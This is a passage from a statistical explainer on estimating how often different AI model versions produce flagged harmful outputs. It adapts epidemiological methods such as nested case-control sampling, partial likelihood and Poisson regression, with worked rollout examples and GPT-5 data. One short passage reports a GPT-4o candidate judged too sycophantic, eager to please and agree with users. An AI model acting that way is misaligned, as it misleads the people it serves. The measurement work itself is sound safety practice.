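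This is good evidence that the shortcut works when coverage is well measured. It is weaker evidence that its estimates are right, because the cohort studies relied on similar surveillance data. If vaccinated people were less likely to get tested, for example, both methods would overstate effectiveness.

The Hungarian team also had to make the two proportions comparable. They left partially vaccinated people out of both the cases and the population, and they compared each week's cases with the coverage two weeks earlier, to allow time for immunity to develop. They reported no results from before week 20, when coverage was still rising quickly, because of published advice against using the method in such periods.

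#### Errors in coverage

A less successful application shows how sensitive the method can be. *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness* (Cohen, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) covers a vaccine that US doctors began giving to young children in 2000. It protected against seven types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that can cause meningitis and blood infections. Coverage with at least one dose rose from 38% in 2001 to 97% in 2009, according to a telephone survey of families with follow-up to their doctors.

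Estimates of vaccine effectiveness against all types of pneumococcus were 70% in 2001 and then became erratic. They were 41% in 2007, 2% in 2008 and −240% in 2009, which would mean the vaccine more than tripled the risk. The inputs barely changed in those three years. Coverage was 98%, 98% and 97% in the population, and 96%, 98% and 99% among cases. If population coverage in 2009 had been 99% instead of 97%, the estimate would have been about zero.

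Errors in coverage were one of several causes. By 2009 only one child among 100 cases was unvaccinated, so the vaccinated proportion of cases depended on that child. Cohen and colleagues also point to the growth of types that the vaccine did not cover, and to the protection unvaccinated children gained from living among vaccinated ones. The method did much better for the seven types in the vaccine. Its estimates were within five percentage points of those from a conventional case-control study in three of the four years that Cohen and colleagues could compare.

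The equivalent for model versions is a nearly complete rollout. If B serves 97% of the turns, a two-point error in its share is large relative to A's 3%, so the estimated ratio is just as sensitive to such errors as it is with a tiny canary.

### Routing probabilities and traffic logs

The simplest source for each version's share is the router's settings. A developer that runs a canary release chooses what fraction of users or requests goes to the new version and can use that number. But the actual split may differ from the intended one. Lindon and Malek cite a case in which a faulty hashing algorithm, the rule that converts a user's identifier into an assignment, skewed the groups. In another case, a data-processing step accidentally removed some users of the new version from the records, and which users it removed depended on their results.

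Engineers call such a discrepancy a *sample ratio mismatch*, and they check for it by comparing the number of users in each group with the intended number. If the router assigns 100,000 users and each has a 10% chance of getting B, about 10,000 should get it. Chance alone will rarely move that number by more than 200, so a count of 12,000 would be a clear sign of a fault.

Other parts of the product can also override the router. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company redirects some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the version that answers may not be the one the user started with. Each version's share should therefore be calculated from the turns it answered, although this does not correct for one version receiving more sensitive requests than the other.

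Aggregate logs provide each version's share directly. A table of turns per version per hour is enough, without any text or user information. Only the proportions matter, so the log can be incomplete. If the logging system keeps a random one in a thousand requests for every version, the shares will be about right even if nobody knows how many requests it discarded.

The share must also describe the turns that could have been flagged. Suppose A serves 900,000 turns and B serves 100,000, and the developer, worried about B, has its grader read all of B's turns but only a random ninth of A's. The grader reads 100,000 turns from each version, so B's correct share for the offset is 50%, although B serves only 10% of the traffic. An analyst who used 10% would overestimate B's rate ratio by a factor of nine.

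### Sampling turns at the time of each flag

An analyst without routing probabilities or complete counts can estimate the shares by sampling. For each flagged turn, the analyst randomly draws m other turns served at about the same time and records which version produced each one. Epidemiologists call this *nested case-control sampling*. The flagged turn is the case and the sampled turns are the controls.

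The design saves work when some information about each subject is hard to collect. Goldstein and Zhang (2009), in *Efficiency of the maximum partial likelihood estimator for nested case control sampling*, give the example of a Swedish study of leukemia and exposure to electromagnetic fields at work. The population was all adult men in the middle of the country, too many to investigate individually, so the researchers compared each of 250 men who had leukemia with two controls matched by year of birth and location.

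The sampled controls replace the full risk set in the partial likelihood. Shin and Saegusa (2024), in *Nested case–control sampling without replacement*, write the contribution of each case i as

exp(β z_i) / Σ exp(β z_j), summed over the case and its m controls.

For model versions, z is 1 for a turn from B and 0 for a turn from A, and exp(β) is the rate ratio R. There is no offset because the controls already reflect each version's share of the traffic. When B serves 10% of the turns, about 10% of the controls come from B.

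With one control per flag, the calculation needs no software. If the flagged turn and its control come from the same version, the contribution is 1/2 whatever the value of R, so the pair provides no information. If the flag comes from B and the control from A, the contribution is R/(1 + R). In the opposite case it is 1/(1 + R). The estimate of R is therefore the number of pairs in which only the flag comes from B, divided by the number in which only the control does. In the example with 200 flags, the expected numbers of pairs are:

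| | Control from A | Control from B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag from A | 144 | 16 |
| Flag from B | 36 | 4 |

The estimate is 36/16 = 2.25, the same as before, although the analyst never knew that B's share was 10%.

Software can handle more complicated cases. *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* shows how to fit a model with one control per event using ordinary logistic regression. The analyst subtracts each control's characteristics from its event's and uses the differences as inputs.

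#### How many controls are enough

Sampling reduces precision somewhat, because the analyst has to estimate the shares as well as the rate ratio. Goldstein and Zhang's result for a true ratio of 1 implies that m controls per flag provide m/(m + 1) of the information in the full risk set. One control provides half, so the estimate is about as precise as one from half as many flags with known shares. Four controls provide 80% and nine provide 90%.

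When R = 1, every turn in the sampled set is equally likely to be the flagged one, so the information depends on how much the version labels vary within the set. On average, the variance within a set of m + 1 turns is m/(m + 1) of the variance in all traffic.

Small canaries often need more controls than this formula suggests. If B has 10% of the turns and a rate ratio of 2.25, one control per flag provides about 35% of the full information and four provide just under 70%. Reaching 90% takes about 20 controls. Essebag, Platt and colleagues (2005), in *Comparison of nested case-control and survival analysis methodologies*, likewise advise that more than four controls can be worthwhile when fewer than 10% of the controls have the exposure under study.

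Essebag and colleagues also show how much the result can vary with the choice of controls. They studied 1,340 elderly patients in Quebec who took the heart drug amiodarone, 53 of whom later received a pacemaker. A full Cox regression found that a high dose about doubled the rate, with a ratio of 2.03. They then drew four controls per case, repeated this 100 times, and got ratios that averaged 2.14 but ranged from 1.27 to 3.59. With 64 controls per case, the ratios ranged only from 1.82 to 2.33. The method is right on average, but with so few events, an analyst who draws a handful of controls per case only once could get a ratio far from the full regression's.

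When the team enlarged the data set to 42,880 subjects, the full regression took 125 times as long as the version that sampled four controls. *Reliability of relational event model estimates under sampling* (2019) also uses sampling to fit a model to 360 million events, so a chatbot's logs are not too large for this method.

When an analysis only compares two versions, however, computing time is rarely a problem, because version labels are easy to count. An analyst who knows the shares should use them, since sampled controls would only add noise. Sampling is more valuable when the analysis also includes characteristics, such as topic, that someone must read the conversation to determine. A grader can then classify a few thousand controls instead of billions of turns.

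The controls must be a random sample of turns. If the analyst picks a random user and then one of that user's turns, infrequent users will be overrepresented and the shares will be wrong for a per-turn comparison. Williams and colleagues avoided this by sampling uniformly from eligible user turns.

### Shares of users, conversations and turns

A version's shares of the users, conversations and turns can all differ if people use one version more than the other, as developers often hope they will. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots built to be engaging, describes A/B tests in which the developer randomly assigns users to the current model or an updated one. Its main measures of success are how many users engage with the model and how much those users use it.

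A version that attracts more use may also be worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarizing New York Times reporting, describes A/B tests before an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model. A candidate called HH did best because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it because they found it too sycophantic, or too eager to please and agree with the user.

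Suppose a developer randomly assigns 10% of users to B, and they like it so much that they send 23% more messages each than A's users do. B then serves 12% of the turns. It might serve 11% of the conversations, if people start more of them and also stay longer in each. As before, 40 of 200 flags come from B:

| Share used in the offset | B's share | Ratio of B to A | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|---|
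| Users | 10% | 2.25 | Flags per assigned user |
| Conversations | 11% | 2.02 | Flags per conversation |
| Turns | 12% | 1.83 | Flags per turn |

The 12% share in the earlier example was a mistake, but all three shares here are correct, and the ratios measure different things. The ratio per user is the ratio per turn multiplied by the increase in use, 1.83 × 1.23 = 2.25. Even if B were as safe as A on every turn, its users would encounter 23% more harmful outputs.

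The ratio per turn better measures how the model behaves, and it is the rate ratio r_k in the four-factor model. For estimating what would happen if the developer released B to everyone, the ratio per assigned user is better because it includes the harm from additional use. A developer that looks only at the ratio per turn could also conclude that B is safer when its users have only added harmless turns. If A's users produce one flag in 10,000 turns, and B's users also produce one flag but add 5,000 turns of harmless small talk, B's rate per turn is a third lower although its users encounter just as much harm.

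The source of the shares, rather than a deliberate choice, often determines the unit. When a router assigns users, its probabilities are shares of users, so using them in the offset gives flags per assigned user. Counts from a traffic log, or controls drawn at random from all turns, give flags per turn. An analyst who takes the 10% from the router's settings and describes the result as a rate per turn will report 2.25 when the per-turn figure is 1.83.

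*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of a customer-service assistant that randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old system and 1,346 to the new one. The test measured handovers to a human agent as a proportion of all turns, rather than of users. For handovers that users had asked for, this rate fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The two groups were almost equal in size but may not have produced equal numbers of turns, so comparing the raw numbers of handovers could have given a different ratio from comparing the rates.

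Events can also be counted by user, which changes the numbers a lot. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are signs in the conversations and not necessarily harmful responses, but the same arithmetic applies to flags. One message is enough to add a user to the weekly count, while that user's other messages lower the rate per message. If a version draws 20 flags per 100,000 turns, a user has about a 1% chance of at least one flag in a week with 50 turns and about a 2% chance in a week with 100. A version that doubled the number of turns per user would therefore nearly double the proportion of users affected, with no change in its rate per turn.

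## What does the method add to dividing flagged outputs by requests?

Dividing each version's flagged outputs by its requests removes the effect of total volume but not of the background harm level. If that level changes while the versions' traffic shares are also changing, the comparison can be distorted. Shares usually change during a release. *SQR*, a paper from LinkedIn (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), says that most online experiments "ramp up", meaning that engineers gradually raise the new version's traffic to 100%.

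### A safer version that looks slightly worse

Suppose a developer replaces version A with version B in two steps. B serves 10% of the turns in the first period and 90% in the second. In both periods, B's outputs are flagged half as often per turn as A's. In the second period, traffic doubles and users' requests become three times as likely to lead to a flagged output, whichever version responds.

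| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns served by A | 900,000 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Turns served by B | 100,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Flags from A | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Flags from B | 10 | 540 | 550 |
| A's flags per 100,000 turns | 20 | 60 | 27.3 |
| B's flags per 100,000 turns | 10 | 30 | 28.9 |
| Ratio of B to A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

Over both periods together, B's flag rate was 6% higher than A's, although it was half of A's in each period. This happened because A served 82% of its turns in the calm period, while B served 95% of its turns in the provocative one. On B's turns, A would have drawn 57.9 flags per 100,000, compared with 27.3 on its own, so B's traffic was 2.12 times as provocative as A's. Multiplying 2.12 by 0.5, the ratio of B's flag rate to A's within each period, gives the overall ratio of 1.06.

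The usual 95% confidence interval for the pooled ratio runs from about 0.92 to 1.22, which excludes the true value of 0.5. More flags would narrow the interval without moving it toward 0.5.

Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing experiment with this problem. An algorithm sent more traffic to whichever of two messages had the better running average, and after day 8 it sent most traffic to one of them. A day-by-day comparison showed that the other message had done better on most days. Fiez and colleagues write that when traffic shares change, the running average estimates "a rather arbitrarily weighted sum of the daily means".

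Pooling the periods distorts the ratio only when the traffic shares and the background harm level both change. If B had served 10% of the turns in both periods, the pooled rates would have been 46.7 for A and 23.3 for B, which gives the right ratio. The pooled ratio would also have been right if the shares had changed but the background harm level had not.

Assuming a stable background is risky. Fiez and colleagues plotted daily results from several marketing experiments that divided traffic evenly. Large changes over time were normal, but the gaps between the options were steadier. In a test of two sign-up pages, Lindon and Malek found that their confidence intervals from different times contradicted one another when they assumed that each page had a constant success rate, but not when they assumed only that the ratio of the two rates was constant. These examples concern marketing and sign-ups,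 but the weekly variation that Williams and colleagues found in flag rates suggests that harmful outputs behave similarly.

### The partial likelihood for the same data

Now suppose the analyst has the flags and B's share in each period, but no turn counts. The odds that a turn comes from B are 1/9 in period 1 and 9 in period 2. If R is the rate ratio of B to A, the probabilities that a flag comes from B are

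p₁ = R / (R + 9) and p₂ = 9R / (9R + 1).

In period 1, 10 of 190 flags came from B, and in period 2, 540 of 660 did. The partial likelihood is

L(R) = p₁¹⁰ (1 − p₁)¹⁸⁰ × p₂⁵⁴⁰ (1 − p₂)¹²⁰.

It is largest when the expected number of flags from B equals the observed number:

190 p₁ + 660 p₂ = 550.

At R = 1, the left side is 19 + 594 = 613, which is too high. At R = 0.5, it is 10 + 540 = 550, so the estimate of R is 0.5.

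To get a confidence interval, we need the amount of information in the flags. Each flag contributes p(1 − p), so the total is

190 × 0.053 × 0.947 + 660 × 0.818 × 0.182 = 9.5 + 98.2 = 107.7.

The standard error of log R is 1/√107.7 = 0.096. The 95% interval for R is therefore 0.5 × exp(±1.96 × 0.096), or about 0.41 to 0.60.

This calculation does not use the total number of turns. But a developer that has turn counts could get the same ratio by dividing within each period, as the table shows. The partial likelihood mainly adds a way to combine many periods, including those with few flags. If period 1 lasted a week and the analyst split it into 168 hours, B's 10 flags would leave at least 158 hours in which the ratio was zero or, if A had no flags either, undefined. Averaging those hourly ratios would not give a usable estimate, but the partial likelihood can still combine the hours because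 it weights each one according to how much information its flags provide.

Fiez and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to divide each period's flag count by the version's traffic share and add the results. This gives 10/0.1 + 540/0.9 = 700 flags for B and 180/0.9 + 120/0.1 = 1,400 for A. These are estimates of how many flags each version would have received if it had served all the turns, and their ratio is again 0.5. This method also needs only flag counts and traffic shares, and in this example its confidence interval is almost as narrow.

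Reweighting has an advantage if the true ratio differs between the periods, because it still compares the two versions on all the traffic, while the partial likelihood gives an average in which period 2 has about 91% of the information. But small traffic shares make the reweighted total erratic, since each flag from B counts as 100 with a 1% canary.

### Poisson regression gives the same answer

Many analysts would approach the table with *Poisson regression*, which fits a Poisson distribution to each count. Let T be the number of turns that version k served in period i. The expected number of flags is then

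T × h_i × r_k,

where h_i is the background harm level in period i. On a logarithmic scale, log T is an offset, log h_i is a separate effect for each period, and log r_k is the effect of the version.

This model gives exactly the same estimate of R as the partial likelihood. To see why, take one period with n flags, x of them from B. Let μ_A and μ_B be the expected counts. For independent Poisson counts, the probability of the data splits into two factors:

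If the flag counts for versions A and B are independent Poisson variables with means μ_A and μ_B, their joint probability is the product of two factors. The first is the Poisson probability of n flags in total, with mean μ_A + μ_B. The second is the binomial probability that x of the n flags come from B, with p = μ_B / (μ_A + μ_B).

In the binomial factor, h_i cancels and only the versions' relative numbers of turns matter, so p is the same as in the partial likelihood. The other factor can be ignored by the same reasoning as in Johansen's proof. For any value of R, the h_i that maximizes the likelihood makes the expected total equal n, so this factor has the same value for every R and only the binomial factors determine the estimate.

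When the versions' shares of traffic are constant within each period, the partial likelihood, Poisson regression with a separate effect for each period, and a binomial comparison within each period all give the same estimate of R. The binomial formula also includes a factor for the number of orders in which the flags could have arrived, but that factor does not depend on R.

Epidemiologists use the same equivalence. Armstrong, Gasparrini and Tobias (2014), in *Conditional Poisson models*, related daily deaths in London to ozone pollution from 2002 to 2006, comparing each day only with days in the same month that fell on the same weekday. Ordinary Poisson regression, a version that conditions on the total deaths in each group of days, and a logistic model all estimated that deaths rose by 0.34% for each additional 10 micrograms of ozone per cubic meter (95% interval 0.03% to 0.65%). The ordinary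 Poisson model had to estimate 419 additional coefficients.

Counts also let us check for *overdispersion*, which is more variation than the Poisson distribution predicts. When Armstrong and colleagues allowed for it, their interval widened to include zero (−0.03% to 0.70%). Flags may well be overdispersed too, because one persistent user can produce many of them.

Leaving out the separate effects for each period brings back the pooling error. Zhong, Tibshirani and Therneau (2019) note in *Approximating the Cox Model*, a guide to a widely used statistics package, that the resulting bias depends on the correlation between the baseline rate and the characteristic under study. In the rollout, B's share and the background harm level rose together, so the bias was large.

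### How wide the time bins can be

Pooling everything is the same as using a single time bin. A bin is safe if either the traffic shares or the background harm level stays constant within it. The shares are easier to check, so the simplest rule is to start a new bin whenever they change.

A daily bin can be too wide if both the versions' traffic shares and the background harm level change during the day. Suppose two equally harmful versions, A and B, share a million turns in a day, half before midday and half after. Before midday, B serves 10% of turns and the background harm level is 20 flags per 100,000 turns. At midday, engineers raise B's share to 50%, and the background level for the rest of the day is 30. Over the whole day, A gets 165 flags on 700,000 turns and B gets 85 on 300,000. Their daily rates are 23.6 and 28.3 flags per 100,000 turns, so B appears 20% worse. Comparing the versions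 separately before and after midday would remove the error.

Once the shares are constant within each bin, making the bins narrower does not change the estimate or its interval. Every flag in such a bin has the same probability of coming from B, so multiplying the likelihoods of two narrow bins gives the likelihood of the wide one. Bins with no flags drop out, as do bins in which only one version served traffic.

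Narrow bins can still create too many groups for the software to handle. Armstrong and colleagues found that ordinary Poisson regression became impossible with somewhere between 500 and 1,000 groups, depending on the computer and program. An hourly analysis would reach that range in three to six weeks. The binomial comparison avoids the problem because it does not estimate an effect for each hour.

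Where to start a new bin is less clear in medical research, because patients' risks don't change on obvious dates. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* lists the need to select intervals as a drawback of Poisson regression. *L0 regularisation for the estimation of piecewise constant hazard rates* (2016) quotes advice to choose intervals based on the subject matter and to use longer ones for rare events, but adds that researchers often choose intervals arbitrarily.

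In medicine, the choice between Cox regression and Poisson regression with time intervals often makes little difference. Dickman's *Replicate a Cox model using Poisson regression* compares the two on 6,274 patients with colon cancer. The hazard ratio for women compared with men was 0.904 with Cox regression and 0.900 with Poisson regression using annual intervals. For the oldest patients compared with the youngest, the ratios were 2.12 and 2.16. The gap was somewhat larger in a kidney data set that Zhong and colleagues divided into only three intervals, where the hazard ratio for sex was 0.47, compared with 0.44 from Cox regression. Wide intervals are harder to justify for model versions, because engineers can move 80% of traffic from one version to another in a minute, while the mixture of patients in a study changes gradually.

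Wider bins can improve precision if the analyst has turn counts and good reason to think that the background harm level is stable. When there are few events per parameter, *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* recommends using the full likelihood, which includes the baseline, and accepting some bias in return for less variance. The gain would be modest in the rollout example, where knowing that the background harm level had exactly tripled would narrow the interval for R from 0.41–0.60 to 0.43–0.58.

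### Flags with the same timestamp

Real records often contain tied event times. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (2026) lists rounding, grouped observations and inherently discrete time scales as causes. A log that records only the hour of each flag would have ties throughout.

*An Accurate Computational Approach for Partial Likelihood Using Poisson-Binomial Distributions* (2025) reviews several proposed corrections for tied failures. The simplest, Breslow's, treats every possible order of the tied failures as contributing equally by using the same risk set for each failure. This is an approximation for patients, but it is exact for model versions, which stay in the risk set, as long as the shares are constant during the tied interval.

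With Breslow's correction, a tied timestamp acts as a time bin. In Dickman's data, 1,687 deaths from the cancer occurred at only 112 distinct times. The hazard ratios and standard errors from Cox regression with this correction matched those from Poisson regression with a separate effect for each of the 112 times to six decimal places.

An analyst who uses survival software on deployment logs should therefore select Breslow's method explicitly, because other corrections may wrongly assume that a failed subject leaves the risk set. If engineers changed the shares partway through a recorded hour, the analyst can split that hour using more precise timestamps or leave it out.

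### Which method to use

For many releases, the Cox machinery is unnecessary. The choice depends on what the developer has recorded and on how often it changed the shares:

| Available data | Sufficient method |
|---|---|
| Turns per version, shares constant throughout | Divide flags by turns over the whole period |
| Turns per version, a few changes in shares, many flags in each period | Divide within each period and compare |
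| Turns per version and hour, frequent changes in shares | Poisson regression with an effect for each hour |
| Flags and shares, no turn counts | Binomial comparison within each bin |
| Shares that change continuously, or details of individual turns such as topic | Partial likelihood, flag by flag |

A team that prefers to work with individual turns can also use logistic regression, marking each turn as flagged or not and fitting a separate intercept for each period. *Survival stacking* (Craig, Zhong and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that this closely approximates Cox regression when each subject's chance of an event in a given period is small. With a few turns flagged in every 10,000, the difference would be negligible. The drawback is that the data set would be large, with a row for every harmless turn.

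### Absolute rates and total harm

The partial likelihood discards all information about how common harmful outputs are. A rate ratio of 0.5 could mean that B draws 1 flag per 100,000 turns and A draws 2, or B draws 1,000 and A draws 2,000. The first difference might not be worth delaying a release, while the second would mean that both versions had a serious problem. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* criticizes medical researchers for often reporting hazard ratios without the baseline, because readers then cannot calculate anyone's absolute risk.

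The ratio also leaves out how much each version is used. If A serves one million turns at 20 flags per 100,000, it gets 200 flags. If B serves three million turns at 10 per 100,000, it gets 300. B has half the rate, but with three times the traffic it produces 50% more harmful outputs. In the rollout, total flags rose from 190 in period 1 to 660 in period 2 while the rate ratio stayed at 0.5, so a developer that watched only the ratio would have missed the increase.

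The method also cannot measure changes that affect both versions equally, such as the shared safety filter, because they cancel out of the comparison. Poisson regression can measure them if the analyst has turn counts and does not give every period its own effect, since those effects would absorb the filter's. The model might instead include the hour of the day, the day of the week and whether the filter was on. The accuracy of its estimate of the filter's effect would then depend on whether the hour and day captured everything else that changed.

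*Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* describes another way to estimate shared effects, which is to shift each source's timeline by a different random amount. A flag from B at noon might then be compared with A at midnight, when the filter was off, so the filter's effect would no longer cancel. The difference in traffic between noon and midnight would no longer cancel either, so the analyst would need turn counts for this method as well.

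### Recovering the baseline with the Breslow estimator

Once the analyst has estimated R, the *Breslow estimator* can recover the running total of the shared baseline, V(t) h(t). At each flag, the analyst adds up every version's traffic share multiplied by its rate ratio:

W = Σ s_j r_j.

The flag then adds 1/W to the running total, where W is the combined flag rate of the versions in service divided by the rate if A served everything. If W is 0.5, the current mixture of versions draws half as many flags as A would, so each observed flag counts as two that A would have drawn.

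In period 1 of the rollout, W = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the 190 flags add 190/0.95 = 200 to the total. In period 2, W = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the 660 flags add 660/0.55 = 1,200. If A had served all the traffic in both periods, it would have drawn about 1,400 flags, compared with the 850 that the two versions drew together. So B reduced the number of harmful outputs considerably, although it produced 550 of the 850 flagged outputs. This assumes that users would have sent the same requests to A.

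The analyst can turn the running total into a rate by dividing its increase over a period by the period's length. *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards* gives Breslow's formula in this form, as the number of events divided by the product of the interval's length and the sum over the risk set. If each period lasted a week, the baseline would be about 1.2 flags per hour in period 1 and 7.1 in period 2.

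The baseline rose sixfold, but we can't tell why from flags and shares alone. Traffic (V) might have grown sixfold with the same kinds of requests, or requests might have become six times as likely to draw a flag (h) with no change in traffic. Both explanations fit the data equally well because V and h appear only as a product, yet a safety team would need to respond differently to each.

Turn counts separate the change in traffic from the change in how provocative the requests were. Dividing 200 by one million turns gives a background harm level of 20 per 100,000 in period 1, and dividing 1,200 by two million gives 60 per 100,000 in period 2. So traffic doubled and the requests became three times as provocative. The analyst needs only the total number of turns in each period, because the shares already give the split between versions.

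The estimate for period 2 is less precise than the one for period 1, even though it uses more than three times as many flags. The 95% interval is roughly 50 to 71 per 100,000 for period 2 and 17 to 23 per 100,000 for period 1. A served only a tenth of the turns in period 2, so most of the evidence about how A would have handled that traffic is indirect and comes from B's flags and the estimated ratio.

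## What if one version replaces another instead of running beside it?

The rollout example worked because both versions served traffic in each period. If a developer instead moves all traffic from version A to version B at a single moment, the partial likelihood cannot compare them. Before the switch, A's share is 1 and B's is 0, so the probability that a flag came from A is

(1 × r_A) / (1 × r_A + 0 × r_B) = 1.

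After the switch, the probability that a flag came from B is 1 for the same reason. Each flag therefore multiplies the partial likelihood by 1, whatever the rate ratio R of B to A. Even with a million flags on each side of the switch, the partial likelihood is 1 at R = 0.1, R = 1 and R = 10, so it cannot be used to estimate R. The information is also zero, because each flag contributes p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the flag came from B, and p is always 0 or 1.

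Poisson regression with a separate effect for each period has the same problem, because a worse version and a period when traffic provoked more harmful outputs would fit the counts equally well. Software can hide this, because many programs drop one of two effects they cannot separate. If a program drops the period effect, it reports the ordinary ratio of flag rates with a confidence interval, as though the background harm level had stayed constant.

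Even a short overlap helps, but only the flags from the overlap count. Suppose A serves all the traffic for two months, the two versions split it evenly for one day, and B then serves all of it for two months. At 400 flags a day, the 48,000 flags from before and after the shared day add no information, while the shared day provides 400 × 0.25 = 100 units if the versions are about equally harmful. The standard error of log R is then 0.1, which gives a 95% interval from about 18% below the estimate to 22% above it.

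Overlaps can also link versions that never ran together. If C later overlaps with B, the ratio of C to A is the ratio of C to B multiplied by the ratio of B to A. The errors accumulate, so two links with standard errors of 0.1 give a combined standard error of 0.14. The calculation assumes that the ratio of B to A would be the same during both overlaps.

### Four GPT-5 models in sequence

Williams and colleagues provide production rates for four successive models but no period in which two of them overlap. They mainly aimed to forecast each new model's behavior by *replay*, which means cutting off a logged conversation after a user's message, having another model version write the next response, and grading that response. After the release, they graded real responses in the same way to check the forecast. They used GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting as the grader.

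The real responses came from the following periods. The last four columns give flags per 100,000 turns:

| Model | Sampling window | Conversations | Hate | Harassment | Sexual content | Violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 7 – Nov 11, 2025 | about 200,000 | 11.4 | 32.0 | 69.4 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 12 – Dec 9, 2025 | about 200,000 | 38.0 | 70.4 | 53.0 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 – Jan 31, 2026 | about 200,000 | 17.8 | 56.0 | 88.7 | 24.9 |
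| GPT-5.4 | Mar 12 – 26, 2026 | about 700,000 | 39.0 | 63.4 | 110.2 | 15.9 |

Because no two windows overlap, the partial likelihood for these data is 1 for every set of rate ratios. Any comparison requires an assumption about how traffic changed between windows.

### A ratio of 2.2 for hateful content

Hateful content rose from 17.8 flags per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4, a ratio of 2.2. The study defines hateful content as abusive, demeaning or violent content aimed at protected groups.

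To find its sampling interval, we need the numbers of flags. If each conversation supplied one graded turn, GPT-5.2 drew about 36 flags on 200,000 turns and GPT-5.4 drew about 273 on 700,000. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/36 + 1/273) = 0.18,

so the 95% interval is about 1.5 to 3.1.

The GPT-5.2 sample was probably larger than this. Williams and colleagues report the rates both as observed and with half a flag added to each count to avoid rates of zero. With 200,000 turns, the extra half flag would raise every rate by 0.25 per 100,000. But the observed and adjusted rates agree to one decimal place for harassment, violence, sexual content and sexual content involving minors, which requires more than 500,000 turns. Some conversations must therefore have supplied several turns.

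With 500,000 turns, GPT-5.2 would have had about 89 hate flags, and the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.8. The correct interval may be somewhat wider because turns from the same conversation are not independent, but it would still exclude 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

### Why the interval omits drift

The interval shows how much the ratio might have differed if the researchers had sampled other turns from the same weeks. It does not account for *drift*, a change over time in what users ask for. If requests in March were 2.2 times as likely to draw hateful output as those in December and January, GPT-5.4 could be just as likely as GPT-5.2 to produce hateful output from the same request.

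Drift of that size is believable. The median variation within one deployment exceeded the median change between adjacent deployments, although Williams and colleagues caution that system-prompt updates confound this comparison. They had to exclude GPT-5.4 because its two-week window was too short, so the comparison does not show how stable the rate of 39.0 was.

The replays measure drift more directly, because the model can stay fixed while the conversations change. GPT-5.1 drew 20.2 hate flags per 100,000 turns on conversations from GPT-5's deployment, but 37.9 on conversations from its own. GPT-5.2 drew 27.6 on GPT-5.1's conversations and 14.3 on its own. So the conversations became nearly twice as likely to elicit hate flags from the first window to the second, and about half as likely from the second to the third.

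The models themselves may have caused some of this. A logged conversation includes earlier replies from the model that served it, and an early hateful reply can lead to more later. The replays therefore reflect both drift in users' requests and the previous model's influence.

An analyst can include drift in the interval by assuming how large it typically is. Suppose the background harm level tends to differ by a factor of 1.5, in either direction, from one window to another. On the logarithmic scale this adds a standard error of 0.41 to the sampling error of 0.12. The combined standard error is

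√(0.12² + 0.41²) = 0.42,

and the interval becomes about 0.96 to 5.0. The data are then just compatible with no difference between the models. Grading ten times as many turns would only narrow the interval to about 0.99 to 4.9, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but not drift.

### Keeping part of the traffic on the old version

The most reliable remedy is to keep some traffic on the old version after the new one launches. Suppose OpenAI had kept 5% of turns on GPT-5.2 and graded ten million turns in all. At the rates above, GPT-5.2 would have drawn 89 flags on 500,000 turns, and GPT-5.4 would have drawn 3,705 on 9.5 million. The interval for the ratio would be about 1.8 to 2.7, only slightly narrower than before, but any drift that affected both models equally would have canceled out.

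Most of those gradings would be wasted because the old model's 89 flags limit the precision. Grading 500,000 turns from each model would take a tenth of the work and give an interval of about 1.7 to 2.8. The offset would then have to use equal shares.

The old version does not need much traffic, since 500,000 turns is about 0.02% of what ChatGPT handled in a day in mid-2025. An overlap of at least a week would still be better than one of a few minutes, because the ratio between the versions may depend on the day and hour.

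Keeping the old version in service means running two models at once and giving some users the one the developer considers worse. This may be unacceptable if the developer is replacing the old version because of a dangerous fault. The developer must also choose at random which traffic stays on the old version, as in a canary release, because users who ask to keep an old model may use it differently from everyone else. The overlap must be planned before the old version is withdrawn.

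### Assuming a smooth background

If the background harm level changes gradually, traffic just before a switch should closely resemble traffic just after it. An analyst with turn counts can then compare the flag rates on either side of the switch.

Comparing shorter periods before and after the switch reduces the error from background trends but widens the interval. Suppose the background harm level rises by 2% a day and the versions are equally harmful. Comparing the week before the switch with the week after makes the new version look 15% worse, because the middles of the two weeks are seven days apart. Comparing only the last day before with the first day after reduces the error to 2%, but it uses a seventh of the flags, so the interval is 2.6 times as wide on the log scale.

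Fitting a trend avoids some of this trade-off. The analyst can model the flag rate as

log(flags per turn) = a + b × (time since the switch) + c × (1 after the switch, 0 before).

The term b captures steady drift, and exp(c) estimates the rate ratio. Unlike the partial likelihood, this model uses the counts over time, and the comparison is possible only under its assumption of smooth change.

Traffic is most likely to change suddenly on release day. A launch attracts curious users, and a developer may introduce new features or system prompts along with the model. In the equation, the whole jump counts as an effect of the model. One check is to fit the same equation at dates with no release. If jumps of similar size often appear on those dates, the jump on release day is weak evidence about the new version.

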